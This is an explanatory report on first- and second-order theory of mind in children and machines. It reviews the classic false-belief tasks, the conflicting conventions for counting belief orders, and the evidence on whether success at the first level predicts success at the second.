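# First-order and second-order theory of mind in children and machines

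## What first-order and second-order theory of mind mean

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states to oneself and others, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. People often do this without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in the purse.

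Developmental psychologists divide theory of mind into levels by how many beliefs are nested. First-order theory of mind is understanding what someone thinks about the world ("Ben thinks the coin is in the tin"). Second-order theory of mind is understanding what someone thinks about another person's thought ("Ada thinks that Ben thinks the coin is in the tin"). Children usually pass first-order tests at about four and second-order tests about two years later, and researchers now give both kinds of test to computer programs as well. Whether performance at one level predicts performance at the other, in people and in machines, depends partly on how one counts the levels and, once that is settled, on what "predict" means.

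### From a chimpanzee to the false belief

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?*. They proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a "theory" because mental states cannot be observed directly and because the system of inferences can be used to make predictions, above all about what others will do.

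Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to get bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars, or lay outside with a box in the way, which was empty in one tape and full of cement blocks in another. The trainer froze each tape near its end, offered Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials and made all three errors on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They granted that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events or choosing what she would have done in the actor's place, and that this experiment could not decide between these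 explanations.

The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman published replies in the same year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), they shared the worry that an animal which knows the same things as the person it is watching can predict what the person will do from its own knowledge, without considering the person's. Bloom and German (2000) give an example in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose A knows that the chocolate is in the basket and sees B looking for food. A may expect B to go to the basket because B believes the chocolate is there, or just because the chocolate is there. Both kinds of reasoning lead to the same prediction unless B is wrong about where the chocolate is, so when B is right, a correct prediction is no evidence for either.

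Dennett therefore suggested a test in which a chimpanzee watches an experimenter use a key to open a locker full of bananas and then leave the key in box A. While the experimenter is away, someone else moves the key to box B. The chimpanzee should expect the experimenter to go to box A if it tracks the experimenter's belief, and to box B if it tracks only where the key is. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested much the same thing, with the animal seeing a key turned or a box taken away while the actor is not looking. He thought that the animal's response could still be explained in terms of behaviour alone, but that the purely behavioural inference would have to be dauntingly complex, while an inference through the actor's beliefs would be fairly simple.

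Passing a false-belief task may not show that a child understands false beliefs. Frith, Morton and Leslie, in *The cognitive basis of a biological disorder*, a 1991 article on autism, suspected that the few autistic children who solved such problems had learned a rule of thumb: people who did not see a change behave as if they did not know about it. Failure is even harder to interpret, because a child also has to follow two characters, remember an object's old and new locations, and understand that the question is where someone *will* look, not where they *should*. Bloom and German concluded that success on a false-belief task is informative about what a child or animal understands, while failure need not be. The same is true of second-order tasks, which give the child more to follow and remember.

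### Three questions about one coin

The best-known stories psychologists use with children, about a boy called Maxi, about Sally and Anne, and about an ice-cream van, are based on a short plot like this one. Ben puts a coin in a blue tin and leaves the room. While he is out, Ada moves the coin to a red tin. Later Ben looks through the window and sees the coin in the red tin, but Ada does not notice him.

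Let p stand for "the coin is in the blue tin". Then B_a p means that Ada believes p, B_b p means that Ben believes p, and B_a B_b p means that Ada believes that Ben believes p. Each B adds one layer of belief, and its subscript marks whose belief it is.

| Question | Order | What it concerns | Answer before Ben looks in | Answer after Ben looks in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the coin? | Zero | p | Red tin | Red tin |
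| Where does Ben think the coin is? | First | B_b p | Blue tin | Red tin |
| Where does Ada think that Ben thinks the coin is? | Second | B_a B_b p | Blue tin | Blue tin |

Before Ben looks in, p is false but B_b p is true, so Ben has a false belief about the coin. Looking in corrects his belief, so B_b p becomes false. B_a B_b p is still true, so Ada now has a false belief about what Ben believes.

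The story tests second-order theory of mind only if the tester asks the last question after Ben looks in. Before then, a child can answer "blue" by working out what Ben thinks, without considering Ada. Afterwards, a child who reports the facts will say "red", and so will a child who works out only what Ben believes. To say "blue", the child has to work out what Ada thinks Ben believes.

Order is the number of layers, regardless of whether the beliefs are true. Testers make the beliefs false for the reason the philosophers gave. The layers can also belong to the same person. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, told children about Max, whose marble someone moved while he was away, and asked what Max would say if asked whether he knows where it is. The right answer is "yes", because Max wrongly thinks he knows. This is a second-order question because it is about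 Max's belief about his own knowledge.

### Why one author's "second-order" is another's "first-order"

Researchers have no standard way of counting orders, which makes the literature confusing. In this report, the order is the number of mental states that a thinker attributes, which is also how most developmental psychologists count. Dennett counted the thinker's own state too.

In Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), an "intentional system" is anything whose behaviour one can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, including people, dogs and chess computers. A first-order system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires, while a second-order system also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. A child who thinks "Ben thinks the coin is in the blue tin" is therefore already a second-order system, because Dennett counts the child's belief as well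 as Ben's.

Dennett's best example is a dog that wanted the chair its owner was sitting in. The dog scratched at the front door, the owner got up to let it out, and the dog ran back and took the chair. If the dog *intended* its owner to *believe* that it *wanted* to go out, the example involves three mental states, and Dennett called the intention third-order. If the dog's own intention is not counted, the example is second-order in the sense used here. Dennett went on to doubt the example because the dog may only have learned that scratching brings its owner to the door. The same objection would apply to Sarah's photographs.

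The psychologist Robin Dunbar and others who study how many nested states adults can follow also include the thinker in the count. Street and colleagues (2026) do the same in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, which compares adults with language models. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can then answer questions about a story that is new to it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare the scores of different models, or of models and people.

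Street and colleagues count "I think you believe" as a second-order statement, so their benchmark's orders 2 to 6 correspond to orders 1 to 5 in this report. They cite studies in which most adults reached at least the fifth order by this count, which means four attributed states. Premack and Woodruff, who set nested inferences aside in their paper, remarked that "only about four steps make our species uncomfortable", but they did not say how they counted a step.

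Hayashi, in *「心の理論」の二次的信念に関わる再帰的な心的状態の理解とその機能*, a Japanese review of research on second-order belief, gives a simple conversion rule: whoever represents a state of order n is an intentional system of order n + 1. Street and colleagues mistakenly equate orders 0 to 4 in an earlier benchmark, by Wu and colleagues, with orders 2 to 5 in their own, which matches five levels with four. Adding one to each of the earlier benchmark's orders gives 1 to 5.

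"First-order" and "second-order" mean something different when they describe representations. Frith and colleagues use "first-order representation" for a record of how things are, such as "ducks are fowl", and "second-order representation" for a record of what someone thinks about things, such as "some monks believed that ducks are fish". The second example attributes only one belief, so the claim that two-year-olds can form second-order representations does not mean that they can follow what Ada thinks Ben thinks.

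| Thought | Form | Order here | Dennett, Dunbar, Street and colleagues | Frith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in the blue tin | p | Zero | First | First-order representation |
| Ben thinks the coin is in the blue tin | B_b p | First | Second | Second-order representation |
| Ada thinks that Ben thinks the coin is in the blue tin | B_a B_b p | Second | Third | No separate term |

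### Three things "predicts" can mean

The claim that first-order performance predicts second-order performance may mean that first-order ability always develops first, that those who do better on first-order tasks also do better on second-order tasks, or that training on first-order tasks improves second-order performance. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

A fixed sequence means that nobody passes at the second level without passing at the first. There is some reason to expect one, since the thought "Ada thinks that Ben thinks p" contains the thought "Ben thinks p". But an observed sequence may not be necessary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes five theory-of-mind tasks that children in North America and Europe master in a consistent order. Children in China, Japan and Singapore master two of these tasks in the reverse order, understanding that a person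 can be ignorant of something before they understand that two people can hold different beliefs.

What a fixed sequence allows one to predict is lopsided, and numbers make this easier to see. Huemer and colleagues gave 129 children, aged roughly three to seven, two stories with a first-order and a second-order question each. Twenty-seven children got both first-order questions wrong. Seventy got at least one of them right but failed both second-order questions, and the remaining 32 had some success at each level. Suppose the sequence is strict, so that none of the 27 could pass at the second level:

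| | Fail second-order | Pass second-order |
|---|---|---|
| **Fail first-order** | 27 | 0 (assumed) |
| **Pass first-order** | 70 | 32 |

All 27 children who failed the first-order questions also failed the second-order ones. Of the 102 who passed the first-order questions, 32 (31 per cent) also passed the second-order ones, compared with 25 per cent of all 129 children. Passing at the first level is therefore a weak predictor of passing at the second. The 31 per cent would be higher with older children and lower with younger ones. A strict sequence, in which no child passes the second level without passing the first, is compatible with any percentage from nought to 100.

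The zero in the table is an assumption. Huemer and colleagues sorted the 27 children by their first-order answers alone and did not report how the children did on the second-order questions. Some of them probably got those right by accident, since a child who wrongly thinks Max knows where the marble has gone will also expect him to say "yes, I know".

Research on individual differences examines how far the people who do better at one level also do better at the other. The usual measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. For the table above it is about 0.30, which is modest even though no one breaks the sequence. A correlation can also be high when many people break the sequence. The three groups of children had average ages of 51, 67 and 74 months, and almost any two skills that improve between three and seven, such as shoe-tying and counting, will correlate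 in a sample like that. A correlation is therefore evidence about theory of mind in particular only if it remains among children of the same age, and preferably of similar language ability and memory.

Transfer between the two levels means that learning one also brings the other, or at least speeds up learning it. A fixed order of acquisition or a correlation between the two levels can't establish transfer. For example, children need to be able to subtract before they can do long division, and those who are good at one tend to be good at the other, but a month of lessons on subtraction will not teach a class long division. To find transfer, researchers have to teach one level and then test the other, against a comparison group that had different lessons. They can never be sure what else children have learned at home, but they can choose every example used to train a neural network from scratch.

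## The children's stories that set the two levels

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief experiment with children in 1983. In their story, which closely followed Dennett's plot, someone puts an object away, leaves, and does not see it move to a new place. Two years later, they published the first test of second-order belief. Most later tests at either level are simpler versions of these two.

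### Maxi, Sally and Anne

In Wimmer and Perner's story, a boy called Maxi has some chocolate. In Hedger and Fabricius's retelling, he wants to put it where he can find it after playing. He puts it in a kitchen cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a different cupboard. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

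Wimmer and Perner tried two stories with this plot on children aged three to nine. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds. If the youngest children had been guessing between two cupboards, about a quarter of them would have been right both times, so the score of zero suggests that they consistently gave the wrong answer rather than guessing.

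Some children might have answered wrongly because they forgot where Maxi left the chocolate, so Wimmer and Perner checked their memory. Four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location in only about 20 per cent of cases. Later researchers often count an answer only if the child passes such checks. *Theory of Mind in Pre-school Aged Children*, which uses the Maxi story to study the children of depressed mothers, requires the child to know where the chocolate was at the start and where it is now.

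The experimenter then said that Maxi wanted either to mislead a rival or to tell a friend the truth about where the chocolate was. Maxi thinks it is in the first cupboard, so he will send the friend there and the rival to the other cupboard, where the chocolate actually is. Children who had answered the search question correctly also got this right 85 per cent of the time, whatever their age. This is better evidence than the search question alone, because a child who knows only that people go back to where they left things can predict where Maxi will look, but not what he will tell a rival.

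Another group of children heard a story in which two characters wanted different things and one said something convenient but untrue. The children had to work out that this was a lie. Four- to five-year-olds did so 28 per cent of the time and five- to six-year-olds 94 per cent. A liar wants someone to believe something false, so recognising a lie arguably involves two nested mental states, a wish about a belief. If so, most of the five- to six-year-olds in the 1983 study could already do something close to second-order reasoning, given a suitable story.

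Two years later, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the story to two dolls and a marble. Sally puts her marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. As controls, the experimenter then asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. The experimenter repeats the story, this time moving the marble to the experimenter's own pocket.

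Baron-Cohen and colleagues designed this version for autistic children, most of whom failed it. They also tested 27 other preschoolers, with an average age of four years and five months. Every child answered all the control questions correctly, and 23 of the 27 (85 per cent) passed the belief question both times. That is well above the 57 per cent that Wimmer and Perner found among four- to six-year-olds. The shorter story probably helped, although the two groups may also have differed. Bloom and German call the Sally-Anne story the "standard version" of the false-belief task.

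### What 178 studies have in common

By the late 1990s researchers had varied the first-order task in many ways, and their results seemed to conflict. Some asked children where Maxi would look for the chocolate, while others asked where he thought it was or what he would say. Maxi could be a doll, a puppet or a real person, and the move could be an accident or a trick. In another common version, a child opens a crayon box, finds sweets, and says what someone who has not looked inside will think the box contains. Several researchers reported that three-year-olds could pass if the task was easy enough.

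To see whether any pattern held across these versions, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled the results of 178 studies. They counted each group of children given one version of the task as a separate condition, for a total of 591. They left out nine conditions in which many children had failed the control questions or dropped out, because the tasks seemed unusually hard or the children unusually confused. Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015), in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*, put the number of children in the analysis at more than 4,000.

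Age, country and four features of the task, including whether someone had set out to deceive the main character, together accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in scores between conditions. Across countries and versions of the task, preschoolers went from scoring below chance to scoring above it. Wellman and colleagues took this as evidence that children's understanding of belief really changes at this age. The difference between younger and older children remained in the easier versions, but it should have disappeared if three-year-olds already understood false beliefs and were confused only by the wording or length of the story.

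The pattern does not show what changes. Bloom and German describe two tasks that three-year-olds fail even though nobody in them has a false belief. In one, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. In the other, a screen hides a box and a basket, with a marble in the box. The experimenter sets a second box and basket in front of the screen, puts another marble in that box, and then moves it to that basket. Asked where the marble behind the screen is, three-year-olds get it wrong. Part of their difficulty may therefore be setting aside something they have just seen. Bloom and German add that children pass simpler false-belief tasks about six months to a year earlier, which someone who believes in a conceptual change can accept by dating the change a little earlier. The same argument comes up at the second level.

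### Infants who seem to know already

Some psychologists think children understand false beliefs long before they can pass the Sally-Anne task. The evidence comes from experiments that measure where infants look and for how long, since infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010) reviews these experiments.

In the best-known of these experiments, Onishi and Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a woman who hid a toy in a green box and later reached into that box for it. For some infants, the toy then moved to a yellow box while she was away. For others, it moved to the yellow box while she watched, then back to the green one after she left. When she returned and reached into one of the boxes, both groups looked longer if it was the box that held the toy, as if they had expected her to try the one where she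 had last seen it. In an experiment by Southgate and colleagues, most 25-month-olds looked in advance at the door a woman would open if she wrongly thought a toy was still behind it.

Baillargeon and colleagues attribute the later failures to the demands of answering a question. A child who hears "Where will Sally look?" has to work out what Sally believes, select that belief as the basis for an answer, and hold back the answer based on where the marble really is. Infants who are only watching have to do just the first. On this account, three-year-olds understand Sally's belief but cannot yet do all three at once.

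Perner and Ruffman gave a simpler explanation of the infants' behaviour. The infants may just link the woman, the toy and the place where they saw them together, and look longer when something breaks the link. Baillargeon and colleagues reply that infants are more selective. After watching someone repeatedly pick up one object, infants look longer when she picks up a second object, but only if it was there and visible to her from the start. If infants were only linking the person with the first object, that link should be equally strong whether or not she could see the second object from the start.

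A more basic problem is that only some laboratories have replicated the looking experiments, so it would be rash to date first-order understanding to the second year of life. The dispute matters less for the gap between the two levels, because the standard second-order tasks also require children to answer a spoken question. If Baillargeon and colleagues are right, however, much of what a child gains at four is the ability to handle the question, and the same could be true at six.

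### Why older children fail an easier question

The psychologist William Fabricius thinks his field has dated children's understanding of false beliefs too early. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, a monograph by Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, develops the idea that four- and five-year-olds rely on a rule that people get things right if they have seen everything and wrong if they have missed something. By this rule, Maxi will go to the wrong cupboard because he was out of the room. There are only two cupboards, and the wrong one is where he left the chocolate, so a child can give the right answer without any idea of what Maxi believes.

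Researchers can test this with a version in which Maxi goes out, comes back, and then watches his mother move the chocolate. He now has a true belief and will go to the new cupboard. Three-year-olds usually get this right. Between about four and seven, children who pass the false-belief version tend to fail this one, and they don't pass both until they are eight to ten. The rule could explain these errors, since children who follow it would expect Maxi to get it wrong because he was away for part of the story.

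Fabricius also used three boxes, according to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green one, and the red one stays empty. Young children said he would look in the blue box half of the time and in the red box the other half, as expected if they know only that he will be wrong. Fabricius concluded that children do not understand false beliefs until they are six or seven, which is about when they pass the earliest second-order tasks. If he is right, most of the gap between the two levels comes from overestimating four-year-olds' understanding.

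In *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) instead attribute four-year-olds' wrong answers to the question itself. Maxi has just watched his mother move the chocolate, so asking where he thinks it is sounds like a trick. They compare this to three people looking at a cat, where one asks another what the third thinks the animal is. The person asked might wonder whether the cat is a robot. A four-year-old who understands that people can be wrong may look for a similar catch and reject the obvious answer, while a three-year-old just gives it.

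If children lack the concept of belief, they should keep failing true-belief questions even without the oddness. If the oddness is the problem, at least some changes that remove it should help. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy made one such change in 2017, and the 2020 paper adds seven experiments.

| Change to the true-belief task | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second character has a false belief (2017) | Aged 4 to 6 | Passed |
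| No spoken question: a helper shows the child where she thinks a sticker is | 75, aged 4 to 7 | Passed at every age |
| The question is about an up-to-date photograph, not a belief | 31, aged 4 to 6 | Passed, but still failed on belief |
| An adult who missed the events asks the question | 73, aged 4 to 6 | At or below chance |
| A slow-witted puppet asks the question | 34, aged 4 to 6 | At or below chance |
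| A puppet that was asleep asks the question | 19, aged 4 and 5 | At chance |
| The character's belief changes during the story | Aged 4 to 6 | Failed |
| The experimenter warns that some questions are for babies | Aged 4 to 6 | Passed under some conditions |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than others. In the sticker task, a child who trusts the helper will pass every true-belief trial, and the four-year-olds may have done this, since they scored below chance when the helper was mistaken. The photograph result also fits Fabricius's view, because his rule concerns people and not cameras. The 2017 experiment and the warning about questions for babies are stronger evidence, because neither change taught the children anything about beliefs, yet they could now answer correctly. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür conclude that the children had the concept all along, though they did not find out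 why some changes worked and others failed.

Their explanation does not account for the three-box result, because asking where Maxi will look when he has missed the move is not an odd question. But the Sally-Anne study suggests that preschoolers know more than that Sally will be wrong. In its second trial they could point to the basket, the box or the experimenter's pocket, and 23 of the 27 chose correctly. If they had known only that she would be wrong, about half should have picked the other wrong place. The comparison is not exact, because they may not have treated an unused box as a serious option. A pass at four is probably good evidence that a child understands false beliefs, but two-location stories alone cannot prove it.

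### The ice-cream van

Perner and Wimmer's second-order story is longer and has more characters. *Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016) reprints a version of it. John and Mary are in the park, where a man is selling ice cream from his van. Mary has left her money at home. The man tells her he will be in the park all afternoon, so she goes home to get it. While she is away, the man tells John that he is moving to the church, where he hopes to sell more. On the way he passes Mary's house and tells her too, but John does not know this. Later John calls on Mary, and her mother says she has gone to buy an ice cream. John runs off to find her, and the experimenter asks the child where John thinks Mary has gone.

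| Event | Where the van is | What Mary thinks | What John thinks | What John thinks Mary thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man promises to stay in the park | Park | Park | Park | Park |
| Mary goes home for her money | Park | Park | Park | Park |
| The man tells John he is moving | Leaving for the church | Park | Church | Park |
| The man tells Mary he is moving | On the way to the church | Church | Church | Park |
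| Mary's mother tells John she has gone for ice cream | Church | Church | Church | Park |

The last column never changes. After the third event, John is right about Mary, who thinks the van is in the park. The fourth event makes him wrong, because Mary learns where the van is and he does not find out that she has. At the end both of them know where the van is, but each wrongly thinks the other still believes it is in the park. The experimenter asks only about John's mistake, so the right answer is "the park".

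The coin story works in the same way, with Ada in John's place and Ben in Mary's. Braüner and colleagues found that all four of the best-known second-order stories follow this pattern, in which one character's belief changes and another, who does not notice, goes on attributing the old belief to the first. They call the assumption behind this a principle of inertia, meaning that people keep a belief until they learn otherwise.

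The child has to apply this principle indirectly, seeing both that John has learned nothing new about Mary and that he expects her to go to the park because he thinks nobody has told her about the move. John reasons about Mary as a child in the Sally-Anne task reasons about Sally. He knows that the object has moved and works out what someone who missed the move must think. Braüner and colleagues show that a formal proof of the answer to the first-order Sally-Anne task fits inside a proof of the answer to its second-order version, in which Sally peeks through a keyhole and sees Anne move the marble.

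This nesting is a reason to expect the first level to come before the second. But it concerns what follows logically from the story, and a child may reach the same answer another way. For instance, Mary says before she leaves that she will be back in the afternoon, so a child could answer "the park" just by remembering that John heard her plan.

Wrong answers are ambiguous here, as in the coin story, because the van is at the church and John and Mary both think so. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* makes this point about second-order stories generally, and later researchers added a third location to separate the errors. Hollebrandse, van Hout and Hendriks instead replaced the van with a church bake sale. Maria tells her brother Sam that she will buy chocolate chip cookies there. Their mother tells Sam that the stall has only pumpkin pie, but when Maria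 arrives she finds only brownies. A postman then asks her what Sam thinks is on sale. The right answer is chocolate chip cookies. A child who says "pumpkin pie" has worked out what Sam thinks, but not what Maria thinks he thinks. A child who says "brownies" is reporting what Maria found.

Perner and Wimmer tested children aged five to ten with the ice-cream story. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan (1994) report in *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism* that children generally did not pass until about six or seven. Miller (2009) reviewed the later research in *Children's understanding of second-order mental states* and put success at about five or six, with some variation between methods. Children pass first-order tasks at about four, so the gap is one to three years, depending on the task.

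### The birthday puppy

Sullivan, Zaitchik and Tager-Flusberg suspected that the ice-cream story was too long and complicated to be a fair test of what young children understand. In 1994 they published a simpler one. Peter hopes for a puppy for his birthday. His mother has hidden one in the basement, but to keep it a surprise, she tells him she got him a toy. Peter goes to the basement for his roller skates and finds the puppy, and his mother does not see him. His grandmother then telephones and asks his mother what Peter thinks he is getting. The experimenter asks the child what the mother says, and the right answer is "a toy".

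| | Ice-cream van | Birthday puppy |
|---|---|---|
| Characters who speak | John, Mary, the ice-cream man, Mary's mother | Peter, his mother, his grandmother |
| Places | The park, the church and two homes | Peter's home and its basement |
| What changes | The van moves, and Mary finds out | Peter finds the puppy, which was there all along |
| Deception | None | Peter's mother lies to him |
| Final question | Where does John think Mary has gone? | What does Peter's mother say to his grandmother? |

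Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan list the ways the new task is simpler. The story is shorter, with fewer characters, places and episodes, and it involves a deliberate deception. The child does not have to follow a question of the form "What does A think that B thinks?". During the story, the experimenter asks what Peter's mother really got him, whether Peter knows, and whether his mother knows that he saw the puppy. The last question checks that the child can follow a sentence about what one person knows about another. The experimenter also reminds the child that Peter's mother does not know what he saw.

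Almost half of the preschoolers in the 1994 study answered the second-order question correctly and gave an acceptable reason. They were between 4 years 1 month and 5 years 3 months old, about the age when children begin to pass the Sally-Anne task. Blackburn and colleagues describe this as the narrowest gap between the two levels that anyone had reported.

Some of the preschoolers who passed may have used simpler reasoning than the question was meant to test. Peter's mother told him that he was getting a toy, so a child who remembers that can say "a toy" without working out what she thinks he believes. The children's explanations would not always reveal this. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan, who based their scoring on that of the 1994 study, accepted "Because Mom wanted to surprise Peter" and "Mom told Peter he was getting a toy", neither of which mentions what one person thinks another believes.

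### Two explanations of the gap

Psychologists have two main explanations of why the second level comes later. According to the conceptual-change hypothesis, which Perner put forward, children who pass first-order tasks still have to discover that beliefs can be about other beliefs. Until they do, they cannot represent what John thinks Mary thinks, however short the story. According to the complexity hypothesis, which Sullivan and colleagues defended, these children already have every concept they need. A second-order story just gives them more to remember, more sentences to understand and a longer chain of inferences to follow.

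The early success on the puppy story favours the complexity hypothesis, because shortening a story should not give children a concept they lack. But it does not refute the conceptual-change view, whose defenders can say that some children make the change by four or five and that the ice-cream story was too hard to reveal it. Bloom and German described this reply in the argument about three-year-olds. Defenders of the complexity hypothesis can just as easily explain why more than half of the preschoolers still failed. As Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan point out, even the puppy story is a good deal longer than a standard first-order one.

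Each side can therefore explain both a pass and a failure. Blackburn and colleagues remark that the debate rests on two stories, the ice-cream van and the puppy. Other evidence has not settled the debate. Miller found that children with better language skills, and those better at controlling their attention and actions, did better on second-order tasks, as the complexity hypothesis predicts. But children might also need language to learn that beliefs can be about beliefs, and Miller concluded that the causes of these correlations had yet to be established.

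Braüner and colleagues favour a version of the conceptual-change hypothesis on logical grounds. Their proof for the second-order task needs a rule that their first-order proof does not, one that lets a person carry out a whole piece of reasoning from someone else's point of view. Anyone who has the rule can apply it repeatedly, so children who have mastered second-order beliefs should need no further insight to follow third- or fourth-order ones. There would then be only two steps to learn, one at about four and the other at about six. Braüner and colleagues admit that this would be difficult to test, because memory load rises so quickly with each level that a child could fail for that reason alone. It is also a conjecture that a rule logicians need in a proof corresponds to something children have to learn.

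If children need only more memory and better language to pass second-order stories, a four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne task should pass the puppy task once their memory and language have improved enough. But a child with an excellent memory could do well on every first-order story and still fail every second-order one if the second level requires a new concept.

Pass rates by age cannot distinguish between these possibilities, or even show that children need the first ability to acquire the second. Suppose that 85 out of 100 four-year-olds pass the Sally-Anne task and 45 pass the puppy task. These totals show that the puppy task is harder, but the 45 could all be among the 85 who passed the Sally-Anne task, or they could include all 15 who failed it.

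Testing the same children on both levels solves this problem only if researchers score the answers separately, which they do not always do. *Desires and beliefs*, a 2025 study that still used the ice-cream story, gave credit for a second-order answer only to children who had also answered the first-order question correctly. This rule is reasonable because it excludes lucky guesses and children who lost track of the story. But it also means that no child can pass the second level without passing the first, whatever the child understands.

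## Whether the same people pass both levels

Some researchers have given the same people both first-order and second-order tasks. A few have retested the same children years later to see whether those who pass first-order tasks early also pass second-order tasks early.

### Following children from four to seven

Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues (2026) tested 203 four-year-olds in a German city, then retested 180 of them at five and a half and 158 at seven and a half (*Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind*). "Advanced theory of mind" is a loose term for what children come to understand after they pass first-order tasks, including second-order beliefs, irony and bluffing.

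| Task | Question | Passed at 4 | Passed at 5½ | Passed at 7½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does someone who has not looked in a box know what is in it? | 75% | 94% | – |
| First-order, contents | What does someone who has not looked think is in a sweet box that holds a toy pig? | 38% | 66% | – |
| First-order, location | Where will a boy look for gloves that he wrongly thinks are in the wardrobe? | 42% | 72% | – |
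| Second-order | What does the mother in the puppy story think her son expects? | – | 35% | 65% |
| Third-order | Does a coach think a boy knows that the coach wants him in the team? | – | – | 76% |
| Double bluff | Why did a captured soldier tell his enemies the truth? | – | – | 78% |

At least one in ten of the oldest children must have passed the third-order task without passing the second-order one, because more of them passed the third-order task. That wouldn't happen if the orders came in a strict sequence. The difference in format probably explains it. In the third-order task, children said whether each of two opposite statements was true, so a child who noticed that they were opposites had an even chance of getting both right by guessing. In the second-order puppy task, children had to come up with the answer themselves.

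Osterhaus and colleagues combined each child's results at each age into a single score. Scores at four had a correlation of 0.31 with scores at five and a half and 0.29 with scores at seven and a half. The correlation between scores at five and a half and seven and a half was only 0.11, which could easily be chance. The 0.29 is the most relevant figure because the four-year-olds answered no second-order questions and the seven-year-olds answered no first-order ones. The score at five and a half mixes the two levels, so the 0.31 partly reflects children taking the same first-order tests twice.

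Even the correlation of 0.29 is small, since it means that first-order scores at four account for about 8 per cent of the variation in advanced scores at seven and a half. Some of that is due to general ability, because the scores at four explained only another 2 per cent once Osterhaus and colleagues allowed for age, language and skill at copying patterns with blocks. An effect at least that large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time even if there were no link, just missing the usual 5 per cent cut-off. They still describe the prediction in their summary as independent of general cognitive ability. A second statistical model supports this, since the link remained significant when they included general ability, but that model fitted the data less well.

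The true link could be stronger, because three pass-or-fail questions are a crude measure. The reliability of the test at seven and a half, meaning how consistently its questions measure the same thing, was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unreliable tests weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

If the test at four was equally unreliable, even a perfect relation would have produced a correlation of 0.47, and the observed 0.29 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.6. This estimate is rough, but it means the weak observed correlation is poor evidence that the two levels are largely unrelated.

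Osterhaus and colleagues also sorted the children at each age into competent and less competent groups, based on their patterns of answers. At five and a half, 96 children were in the competent group, including all 27 who had been in it at four.

| | Competent at 7½ | Not competent at 7½ |
|---|---|---|
| **Already competent at 4** | 21 | 6 |
| **Competent only by 5½** | 36 | 33 |

(The paper gives the first number as 26 in one place, but only 21 fits its percentages.) Of the early starters, 78 per cent were competent at seven and a half, compared with 52 per cent of those who caught up by five and a half. An early start helped, though many late starters did just as well. The 39 children in the right-hand column had passed the easier tests at five and a half and then did badly on harder ones, so they had not lost any ability.

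Osterhaus and colleagues call the 33 children in the bottom right "partial achievers" and take them as strong support for the conceptual-change hypothesis. They argue that under the complexity hypothesis, success on simple tasks should carry over to harder ones. But the complexity hypothesis also allows for partial achievers, such as a child whose memory can cope with a short story but not a long one.

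Their other argument concerns executive function, the ability to hold information in mind, resist impulses and switch between rules. The tests included repeating digits backwards and saying "night" to a picture of the sun. Executive function at four predicted advanced theory of mind scores at seven and a half but not scores at five and a half, and executive function at five and a half did not predict later scores. If second-order tasks only demanded more executive function, it should have predicted later theory of mind throughout childhood. Osterhaus and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid view, in which early understanding carries forward but children also need a new insight, and executive function helps mainly when their concepts are changing.

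One significant link out of three is weak support for this conclusion. The executive function tests changed with age, and 88 per cent of the children counted as competent at five and a half, which left little variation to predict. Osterhaus and colleagues accept that this may have hidden some links. They also found that children with better executive function had better theory-of-mind scores at every age, as the complexity hypothesis predicts.

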